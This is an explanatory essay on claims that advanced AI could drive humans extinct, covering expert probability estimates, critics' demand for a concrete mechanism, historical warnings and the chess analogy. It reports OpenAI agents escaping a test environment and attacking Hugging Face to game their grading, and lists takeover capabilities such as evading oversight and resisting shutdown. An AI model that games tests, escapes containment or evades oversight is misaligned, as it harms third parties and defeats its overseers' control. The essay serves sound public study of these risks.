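# Would advanced AI drive humans extinct? The demand for a mechanism and the comparison with chickens

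## The extinction claim and the steps of the argument

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems far more capable than people cause the death of every human being. AI developers have debated it for decades, mostly among themselves, but the debate reached the wider public in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology might kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Two days later the post had over 150 million views, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

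Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of keeping an AI system acting on human intentions as it grows more capable. He replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Axios printed all three statements in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and called the warnings impossible to validate.

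The statements are narrower than much of the coverage suggested. The 10% is Hubinger's personal view, as the Financial Express pointed out in *'AI could kill all humans'*, although a summary box in The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributed it to the company. Neither man was talking about the AI of 2026. Hubinger wrote in a follow-up, quoted by NDTV, that the risk from present models is low. He worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human help. Coxon told CNN that the worst current models can do is hack into something and damage infrastructure, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

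Reporters then asked how it would happen. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* asked, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" A CNN story that Scripps News carried asked how software would kill 8.3 billion people in a decade. Forlini called Coxon's post vague and short of examples, but she mainly wanted evidence of negligence at the companies and something regulators could act on, which is different from asking for a method of killing. Any answer to the reporters' question depends on exactly what Coxon and Hubinger are predicting, and people on both sides use several words for it as if they meant the same thing.

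### Extinction, takeover and the other terms

Extinction is the death of every human being. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told CNN in a story carried by Scripps News that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying". A plague that killed 99 percent of people would be an unprecedented catastrophe but not extinction, because some 83 million people would still be alive.

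Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes. If AI ran the world and a million people lived on, that would be takeover without extinction. Extinction could also happen without takeover, for example if a terrorist group used an obedient AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, distinguishes the two. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and "if that happens then most people could die", as Axios quoted him in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He expects the loss of control, but he describes the deaths only as possible and doesn't say that everyone would die. Chivers' report for Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026),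 nonetheless had extinction in its headline and quoted Christiano on "irreversible loss of control" in its summary.

Disempowerment is broader than takeover. It means that humans lose the ability to decide their own future, suddenly or gradually, and they may give it away themselves. Suppose that governments and companies hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each time for a sensible reason, until nobody can take those decisions back. People would be disempowered even though no machine had seized power. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on society-wide risks from AI, has this process in mind when he says that "we are handing over more and more power to it", in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call it gradual disempowerment. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines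 on the future of AI* (2025), they describe many interacting social systems that each drift away from human control.

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every cognitive task, including planning and research. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess. The term refers only to ability, so a superintelligence could exist without any takeover or disempowerment, for example if it did only what an elected government asked of it.

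A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, and it does not have to be superintelligent to do so. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, software that carries out tasks with little supervision, got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They did it mainly to find out how the test graded them and to game it, according to the investigation summarised in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Nobody at OpenAI had intended that. Conversely, a superintelligence that built a plague because its owner ordered one would be aligned with its owner.

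### The five premises

The argument that an AI would kill everyone of its own accord has five premises.

1. People will build AI much more capable than humans.
2. That AI will have goals of its own, and they will differ from ours.
3. Those goals will give it reason to take control or resources from us.
4. It will be able to take them.
5. Humans will not survive this.

Researchers have repeatedly estimated how soon premise 1 might come true. AI Impacts, which has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, asks when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which respondents thought this as likely as not was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the round of December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The estimate depends heavily on the question's wording. When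 AI Impacts asked a similar-sounding question, when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098, and the researchers could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Coxon's "end of the decade" requires premise 1 to come true by about 2030, well before the median estimate under either wording.

Hubinger's admission is relevant to premise 2, that the AI's goals will differ from ours. If no company has a plan for aligning a superintelligence, any goals it ends up with will depend partly on luck. This removes one reason to expect good goals, but it does not show that the goals will be bad, or even that the system will have lasting goals.

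Premise 3, the motive, doesn't require the AI to hate people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a blog post in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, called it more probable that the AI "simply doesn't care about us much either way". In that scenario, it would wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that humans are using. This reasoning rests on a general claim called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would want some of the same things as means to those goals.

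The reporters were asking about premise 4, that the AI would be able to do it. Coxon wrote of systems that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". Present systems fall short of that. Axios noted that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found they could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, an AI would first have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Only some of these are thinking skills. Access to the physical world depends on what people have built and connected, which is much of the reason premise 4 does not follow automatically from premise 1.

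The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard reason for premise 5 in his book *Superintelligence*. Human bodies consist of useful material, and people need many more nearby resources to survive, so an AI that took those resources for its own purposes could quickly leave nobody alive. Soares compressed most of the argument into one sentence for the CNN story in Scripps News. If escaped AIs have any goal that more computers would serve, and if they do not care about people and have no reason to build them a safe habitat, then by default "they just transform the world into a configuration that we cannot survive". The two conditions correspond roughly to premises 2 and 3, and the quoted clause is premise 5. Premise 4 is a substantial claim, but the sentence only implies it with the word "escaped".

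All five premises have to hold. The probability of extinction by this route is therefore a product,

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1–2) × P(4 given 1–3) × P(5 given 1–4),

and it can never exceed the smallest factor. Somebody who gives every factor 90% arrives at 59%. With 63% for each, the product is about 10%, close to Hubinger's figure, and with 25% for each it is about 0.1%. People who differ moderately at each step can thus end up hundreds of times apart. Nor are the steps independent. The further beyond human ability someone imagines the AI of premise 1 to be, the less there seems to be left to prove about its ability to win, and a good deal of the quarrel over mechanism comes from people picturing different machines.

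The common objections attack different premises. Critics who say that nobody has given a mechanism dispute premise 4, the AI's ability to take control. They partly dispute premise 5 as well, because even an AI that had won control would need some process that reached people in the most remote villages. If these critics are right, a motive would not be enough for an AI to cause extinction. Other critics say that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. They dispute premises 2 and 3, the separate goals and the motive. If they are right, even a complete and convincing description of how an AI could kill everyone would give no reason to think that it would.

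Defenders use the comparison with animals to support premises 3, 4 and 5. Humans clear forests and fill sheds with chickens for reasons other than hatred of animals. The animals can neither prevent this nor understand how people do it, and many species have gone extinct. The comparison does not support premise 1, and it assumes that the AI's interests will differ from ours as ours differ from a chicken's.

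### People who use AI to kill

AI could also drive humans extinct while doing as it is told. Axios divided experts' fears into humans losing control of extremely powerful AI and humans turning it into a weapon, for instance by having it help them make biological or chemical agents. The weapon scenario needs neither premise 2 nor premise 3, since a person supplies the goal and the motive. It also needs only a weaker version of premise 1, because an AI that surpassed the best virologists but was mediocre at everything else might be enough.

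This version of the argument does need a person or group that wants everyone dead, themselves included, or that is reckless enough to release something it cannot stop. Few people with the means have wanted that. The argument also needs its own versions of premises 4 and 5, so the demand for a mechanism applies to it in full. The point that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate does not affect it. Experts rank this kind of danger high. MIT researchers asked a panel of 272 experts to pick their top three worries from 24 categories of AI risk, and weapons and cyberattacks came up most often, at 26.8%, as IDM reported in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But the panel counted a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, as a catastrophe, and extinction would kill more than eight thousand times that many people.

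### The probabilities people give

Stated probabilities range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. On extinction itself, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both figures come from a note by the mathematician Klainerman, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high", in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has said 10 to 20%, according to Axios. An earlier tournament of experts and practised forecasters, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, put extinction from AI this century near 3%, IDM reported. The newest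 large expert survey is the AI Impacts round of December 2024, published in September 2026. Its median was 10% and its mean 18.3%, Portfolio reported, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. For "doom", however each speaker defines it, the estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist.

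Estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on who answers. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks that staff of the frontier companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Some sceptics are missing too. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions for the 2023 round and declined to take part because he thought many of them came from a "doomer" perspective. When another team asked AI researchers an open question about their concerns, 3% mentioned existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This is consistent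 with a median estimate of 10%, since a person can give extinction a one in ten chance and still spend more time worrying about misinformation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much higher mean estimate, 50.5%, among people at a Harvard event on the subject before it started. The estimates by Irving and Nanda come from interviews whose organisers recruited through their own contacts and admit that the sample is not representative, SMARTmania noted. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the survey question to 241 language models and concluded that they were probably repeating the published polls. Hinton, who has given several estimates himself, told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

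The larger problem is that many of the figures are not about extinction. The AI Impacts question covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and in the 2023 round the mean answer was 16.2%. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* shows that respondents in that round also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of machines that surpass humans at everything, and gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a mean of 9%. The 10 to 25% that people attribute to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and the 20% from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, is for AI that "turns out catastrophic"; *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes both. In the spring of 2026 the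 Forecasting Research Institute asked about a different event, AI causing the death of at least a tenth of humanity, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. A researcher who was nearly sure that AI would take over the world but keep every human alive could answer 90% to the AI Impacts question and zero to a question about the chance that AI kills everyone.

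## The objection that no causal pathway is given

Few of the people who gave these probabilities described how everyone would die. Coxon conceded on X that he needs to "work on" explaining how AI would end humanity, and added, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. Critics suspect that there are no specific scenarios to convey. They want a causal pathway, meaning a sequence of steps, each physically and socially possible, that leads from an AI's existence to the death of all humans.

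The objection can be made even if AI becomes superintelligent. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) grants for the sake of argument that machines are superintelligent, that they are trying to take over and that nobody can unplug them. He argues that somebody still has to explain how this leads to "the complete annihilation of the human species". Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, says he has never seen anyone from the doomer camp do so with "nuance and sophistication". He calls the account in Soares' book the best attempt so far, but weak and unconvincing. Of the five premises, he grants the first three and asks for the fourth and fifth.

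"Show me the mechanism" can mean at least three things, though, and critics rarely say which one they want.

1. **Possibility.** Show that AI could cause extinction at all, by describing one pathway that would work.
2. **Likelihood.** Show that extinction is probable enough to matter, using a model whose parts other people can check.
3. **Prevention.** Show what to do about it, by describing a pathway specific enough for somebody to block.

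Whether something is possible, how likely it is, and how to prevent it are separate questions, and answering one may not answer the others. Astronomers can describe how a passing star could drag the Earth out of its orbit, which shows that it's possible, but the chance in any given century is so small that nobody plans for it. Likelihood depends on all the pathways together, including those nobody has thought of. Sometimes people can estimate it without knowing any pathway in detail. An insurer can estimate the risk of burglary from past claims without knowing which window the next burglar will use, though even a perfect estimate wouldn't tell a homeowner which window to lock. Human extinction has no past cases to estimate from, so critics ask for a model instead.

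Suppose, for illustration, that there are twenty independent pathways to extinction, each with a 0.5% chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, close to Hubinger's figure. Describing one pathway in detail shows that extinction is possible, but a critic can fairly answer that this pathway has a 1 in 200 chance of happening. If a government blocks it completely, the total falls only to 9.1%.

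### Who is asking for what

Marcus is mostly asking about possibility, and so was an AI professor in Freethink's 2023 article *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*. A group of prominent researchers had just signed a 22-word statement calling extinction from AI a global priority. The professor replied that they had given "no tangible scenario". The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, listed eight categories of risk on its website, but the professor could see how only one, weaponisation, might lead to extinction. That same month, senators had to ask Altman twice for his worst-case scenario before he answered that the technology could "cause significant harm to the world". The professor's complaint was fair, because extinction is a much more specific prediction than significant harm.

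Two MIT Technology Review journalists disagreed about whether AI could kill everyone when they answered subscribers' questions in September 2026, in a piece the magazine's Japanese edition published as *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？* (2026). Grace Huckins thinks it unlikely but takes the warnings seriously. Will Douglas Heaven flatly says no. In his view, the stories people tell about it are unconnected to what the technology can do or where it is heading, according to the fuller text in Halk TV's *Yapay zekâ gerçekten hepimizi mahvedebilir mi?*. Business Today reported only a milder version, that there is no realistic pathway from present-day capabilities to extinction. Hubinger could accept the milder version, since he also thinks the risk from present models is low. He and Heaven disagree about where AI is heading, and Heaven gives no argument for his view on that point in his answer.

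Heidy Khlaaf's objection is about likelihood. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that scientific claims "require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments", in the story that Scripps News carried. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Hubinger's forecast is hard to falsify. Someone who gave extinction a 10 or 15% chance would have expected people to be alive in 2036, and if everyone is dead, no one will be left to check the forecast. But any forecast that gives a single event a low probability is hard to falsify, including the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth. The asteroid forecast is scientific because astronomers measured the orbit and the law of gravity has survived many tests. So the reasonable version of Khlaaf's demand is that the parts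 of the forecast should be testable, even if the whole is not.

Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, makes nearly this point in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because each contains "critical untestable assumptions" about the events that would lead to extinction. A post on Talking Points Memo objects to people putting numbers on things they have no framework for, and says it is unclear how software in a data centre would reach the physical world. It suggests thinking about a rogue AI that seizes the Pacific Northwest's electrical grid, since people can at least work out how possible that is.

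In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen called on those who warned of AI doom to put their case into a formal model. Its makers would have to state their assumptions, and others could attack those assumptions one at a time, but the inputs would be no better known. The extinction argument already relies on a very small formal model, the product of five probabilities, and its result is a guess because the probabilities people put into it are guesses.

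Forecasts of an AI catastrophe vary widely. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, contrasts two sets of them in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe kills most of humanity by 2200. A study of 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put extinction from AI by the end of this century at 0.38%, eighty times lower. The events and dates differ, which accounts for some of the gap, but the second study also gave only a 2.1% chance that AI kills even a tenth of humanity by the end of the century. Véliz concludes that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because if nobody has a model, the low estimates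 are as unsupported as the high ones.

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that appealing to an unfathomable superintelligence is "handwaving". He doesn't mind it in casual conversation or debate, but he thinks laws and regulations need a "chain of physical evidence" and measurable consequences. A lawmaker has to forbid or require something in particular, so Xing sees the missing steps as a practical problem as well as a scientific one.

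Dubber and Lazar (2025) press the demand for prevention hardest, in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They argue that AI safety researchers mostly describe loss of control vaguely and from general principles, which shows that a catastrophe is conceivable but not how to act. For example, they cite a paper in which Bengio and colleagues warn that a superintelligence's goals could clash with ours but do not explain how it would turn that clash into large-scale damage. Dubber and Lazar worry that governments that hear only a string of conditional probabilities may conclude that they can wait for clearer signs.

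Dubber and Lazar also provide the kind of causal pathway they ask of others. In it, states build autonomous cyber weapons to threaten each other's electricity, fuel and water, and field them before testing them properly because rivals are doing the same. Then one of the weapons gets out of control. Unlike a rogue tank, which soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, software can copy itself and keep operating. None of this needs a superintelligence, although Dubber and Lazar admit that reliable planning without human help was still only a technical possibility when they wrote. They recommend keeping such weapons away from rogue actors, researching ways to disable them, and building infrastructure that can run without computers.

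This is a good answer to the demand for prevention, but it doesn't explain how humans would go extinct. Dubber and Lazar set out to explain catastrophes, which for them start at about the size of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. They could be specific because they relied on technology that mostly existed already. Anyone who describes human extinction has to rely on abilities that no AI has yet shown, and so can be much less specific.

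Specific stories can also mislead people about likelihood. The Information Age column *How would AI actually kill all humans?* ranks five scenarios from vaguest to most precise and argues that this is also roughly the order from least to most probable. But each added detail can only lower a scenario's probability, even if it makes the scenario easier to check. "An AI kills everyone with a virus from a mail-order laboratory" can't be more likely than "an AI kills everyone with a virus". A vivid and well-researched scenario might persuade somebody that extinction is possible but also make them overestimate how probable that scenario is.

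Philip Ball and Sasha Mudd, both writing in Prospect, have different complaints. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, writes that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". In his view, the AI industry set the terms of the debate, and journalists assumed that the people who build the technology must know best. This matters because, without a model, the main support for a figure like Hubinger's is the standing of the person who gives it, and knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone an expert on epidemics or war. Still, Ball's argument only removes a reason to believe the claim. It doesn't show that the claim is false, since a company can profit from a true story.

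Mudd (2026), in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, treats the vagueness as a failure of imagination. People can picture the mushroom clouds of a nuclear war or the hospitals and morgues of a pandemic, but losing control of a superintelligence is "much more abstract". She borrows an idea from the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima of a "Promethean gap" between what people can produce and what they can imagine. If she is right, even a true warning about AI would seem vague and unreal to most people. Its vagueness is therefore only weak evidence against it, though it doesn't support the warning either.

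### Earlier warnings and their mechanisms

The columnist who wrote *Will AI Kill Us All?* in The American Conservative grew up with predictions of the end from nuclear war, nuclear winter and then climate change, and is therefore a little sceptical of the latest warning. That is a natural reaction, but a failed warning tells us little about AI unless we know what the people who gave it could explain at the time.

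In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested to his colleagues that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and fuse more nitrogen, and so on around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was practically impossible. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusion would produce with the energy that the hot air would radiate away. The losses were larger, even on assumptions that favoured ignition, so any such fire would go out. Teller's warning was wrong, and physicists could show this because the pathway he proposed was short and they knew how to calculate every step. Even so, the report called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

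The warning about the ozone layer turned out to be right, although the pathway first proposed lacked the step that did the worst damage. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would release their chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because the reactions release it again. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss from this cause. Manufacturers wanted proof, and estimates of the eventual damage rose and fell for a decade. Then in 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. The models had not predicted this because they left out reactions on the ice particles of polar clouds, which make chlorine far more destructive.

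The ozone case partly supports people who warn about AI. It shows that scientists who know only part of a causal pathway can underestimate a danger, and that governments can act before the full pathway is known. The United States banned most uses of the gases in spray cans in 1978, seven years before Farman's paper. But Molina and Rowland had named a product that governments could ban and chemical reactions that others could measure in a laboratory. Coxon has not offered anything comparable to explain how a superintelligence would cause human extinction.

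Nuclear winter is harder to classify. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in 1955 that radioactive fallout from a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from burning cities and forests could darken the sky. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and colleagues modelled the resulting cold a year later, and a companion article by a group of biologists said that human extinction could not be excluded. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more realistic model of the atmosphere and found much milder cooling. Later models again predicted severe cooling, and a 2022 study estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. That would still leave survivors. So the extinction warning came 27 years before the mechanism that scientists now take most seriously, and that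 mechanism, which has never been tested, may well fall short of extinction.

The three cases suggest that a warning can be true even when its causal pathway is incomplete, though they are too few to show how often such warnings are true. In all three, however, the people giving the warning named a physical process that somebody could then investigate. The extinction argument relies instead on an agent that chooses its own method, and no equation describes that choice.

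### The replies

Defenders have a good reason for disliking specific scenarios, since each one invites the reply that it can be stopped. Critics point out that the controls for nuclear weapons are not connected to the internet, or that a plague is hard to make. Even if these replies are correct, defenders still think everyone will die, because a clever opponent would pick a method that people had failed to block. Soares told CNN that he worries about an AI that "does not need to take our nukes" because it could build its own or something better. He thinks the details don't matter, much as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play.

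This reply has some force against the demand to show that extinction is possible. Refuting one scenario doesn't show that extinction is impossible, just as blocking one of the twenty invented pathways barely changed the total. But the reply doesn't show that extinction is likely, because nobody knows how many pathways are left or how probable they are. Information Age calls this a catch-22, since only a superintelligence could check what a superintelligence would do. Defenders also can't present scenarios as support and then treat their failure as irrelevant. If a convincing pathway would make Soares' claim more probable, the failure of a proposed one has to make it at least slightly less probable.

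Prevention is still possible if the reply is right. Every pathway requires somebody to build the AI, so a government that stopped its construction would block them all, including those nobody has imagined. This is roughly what Soares wants. But it would be enormously expensive, and a government would want to know that the danger was likely before doing it.

Another reply is that critics place the burden of proof on only one side. They want a model of how AI kills everyone, but nobody has a model showing that a superintelligence would leave us alive. In other industries, the builder normally has to show that its product is safe. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor must satisfy the regulator, and the regulator does not have to describe in advance how an accident would happen.

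By itself, this reply doesn't meet any of the three demands. It changes who has to establish likelihood, and whether that is reasonable depends on what the argument is about. If the question is what to believe, everyone who gives a number should offer some support for it, whether the number is 50% or 0.01%, and so should Heaven, who answers with a flat no. It makes more sense to put the burden on a company when the question is whether it may build something. Even then, there must be some initial reason for suspicion, or every inventor would have to prove that a new household appliance won't cause human extinction. The Freethink professor, who put the burden on those who claim that AI could cause extinction, was asking for that initial reason.

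The most useful reply to Khlaaf is that people can already test some parts of the argument. If the premises about goals and motives are right, AI systems should sometimes pursue their assigned task by means their makers did not want, with greater consequences as the systems become more capable. That prediction could have failed, but the attack on Hugging Face is an instance of it. Huckins writes that the doomers' predictions about AI's capabilities and alignment have been uncomfortably accurate in recent years, though she adds that their darkest predictions need not follow. She doesn't count the predictions that failed, and without that count their track record is weak evidence.

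Such evidence gives some support to the early premises, but it doesn't yet establish whether humans would survive a hostile superintelligence. It also counts only where the two sides predicted different things. The Los Angeles Times column discusses the same kind of incident and concludes that the AI systems were still under the control of their handlers, who had encouraged the behaviour and stopped paying attention. Misbehaving agents fit that explanation as well as Soares'. A better test would be whether the misbehaviour fades as companies supervise their systems more carefully, or persists and becomes harder to detect. Another would be whether an AI can finish a long project in the physical world, such as running a laboratory, without people fixing its mistakes. Marcus and Soares would probably predict different results on both tests, and a failure at any particular step would show regulators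 where a safeguard might work.

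## Whether defeat can be predicted without knowing the method

Soares' chess analogy is the standard reply to anyone who asks how an AI would win. We can predict that a chess champion, in most versions Magnus Carlsen, would beat an amateur, even though we can't predict his moves. If we can predict a superintelligence's victory in the same way, not knowing how it would win matters much less.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, published the argument in an October 2008 essay, "Belief in Intelligence", using Garry Kasparov as the chess champion. Yudkowsky could not guess Kasparov's next move any better than a lesser grandmaster's, since in either case he could only look for a good move himself. But because he believed Kasparov was the better player, he could still make a testable prediction about who would win. He also gave the example of a friend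 driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, where he could not predict any of the turns but could predict that they would reach the airport.

The current version is on the book's website, under the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* It replaces Kasparov with Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. According to the answer, the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals. A passage published by the Future of Life Institute makes the same point about single moves, arguing that a human master's best forecast of a modern program's next move is whichever move will lead to a win.

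In a later discussion of *Belief in Intelligence*, a reader objected that coins are not intelligent, yet anyone can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads without being able to predict a single toss. The objection is right, but any such prediction needs a basis, as the insurer's forecast of burglaries does. The prediction about coins is based on statistics, and the one about Kasparov is based on knowing what he wants and how often he gets it.

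### What makes the chess prediction sound

Chess players measure skill in Elo points, which they gain by winning and lose by losing. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a rating gap of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.01, or about 99 points from every 100 games. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3700, which is 818 points above the human record of 2882.

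This prediction is reliable because the players' aims are opposed, the rules are fixed, both sides start with equal forces, and there is a long record of past games. A conflict between AI and humanity might have none of these features.

In chess, one player's win is the other's loss. The chess comparison can't show whether an AI's aims would conflict with ours in this way, which is the subject of premises 2 and 3. Yudkowsky could predict that his friend would arrive at the airport because he knew where his friend was going. The book's website likewise predicts only that a smart AI will reach "whatever destination" it was steering toward. Someone who accepts this still needs a separate reason to think that the AI would steer toward an outcome in which humans are dead.

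The fixed rules matter because they limit both players to legal moves. Kasparov can't move twice in a row, and the amateur can't lock him out of the room. In a real conflict, people could cut off an AI's electricity, and an AI could use a technology its opponents had never heard of. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, thinks that secret information, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side. They probably do on average, but they also make the result harder to predict than that of a chess game.

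No AI has ever fought humanity, so neither side has a rating for such a contest. Ratings also don't carry over from one game to another, and Stockfish's chess rating of 3700 can't be used to predict how it would do at poker. The closest evidence comes from contests in particular skills. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes a hypothetical game in which all the world's grandmasters together choose one move a day against AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in under 24 hours. Its author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero, though nobody has run the experiment. If the bet is a good one, eight billion people might not be much safer than one, although the bet concerns only chess.

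The biggest difference between chess and a conflict with AI is in the starting forces. Carlsen and the amateur each start with sixteen pieces, whereas humans would start with nearly everything, including the data centres the AI runs in.

### Starting without a queen

Odds games in chess, where the stronger player starts with one or more pieces missing, test how far material makes up for skill. titotal, rated about 1100, played Stockfish 14 at full strength. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives titotal a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning, though the formula is crude for gaps this large. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten.

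titotal's method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, titotal began with 39 points against 30. Once both sides had lost their knights and bishops, the count was 27 against 18. This raised titotal's advantage from 30% to 50% and left fewer pieces to set traps with. titotal concludes that there will always be some imbalance of resources too large for intelligence to overcome.

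The results were very different when Stockfish played without a rook. titotal lost about 20 games in a row before managing a draw, and needed some 30 more to win one. A rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game, and by the time titotal could use the extra one, Stockfish had won back most of the advantage. Extra material helps little if a player can't use it in time. This is a problem for the view that armies and power stations are like an extra queen for humanity, because governments would have to notice the danger, agree on it and act while they still controlled them.

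Stockfish is also a poor test, because it chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. When it is a queen down, it evaluates every line of play as lost and so doesn't favor the ones that confuse people. Volunteers have since adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, for odds games by training it against programs that imitate human players, so it learned which positions lead people into mistakes. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs these versions on his home computers. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman (2025) reported that a player with three minutes plus two seconds a move needed a Lichess rating of 2767 to break even against Leela without its queen when Leela had white, and 2607 when it had black. titotal's Lichess rating for fast games was 1200.

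So with an extra queen, a weak amateur could beat the earlier engine, but beating the better-designed one took roughly an international master, the title below grandmaster. More calculation alone would not have done this. *Search-contempt* (2025) found that earlier versions of Leela played odds games better as they examined more positions, but only up to around 800 positions when playing without the queen. Past that, they began to play like ordinary engines and did worse. A new search method then added about 150 Elo points against humans online. A safe handicap estimated from the Stockfish games would have been far too small, and an estimate of how much of an advantage humanity needs over an AI could be wrong in the same way.

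Humans do much better with more time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares two sets of games in which Leela started without a rook. In fast games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a rating of 2909. In Jerusalem, its opponents were weaker but had ninety minutes each, and it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, for a rating of only 2321. Leela was still hard to beat. Every player who won a game scored at least 97% on one computer measure of accuracy, and some players lost with over 90%.

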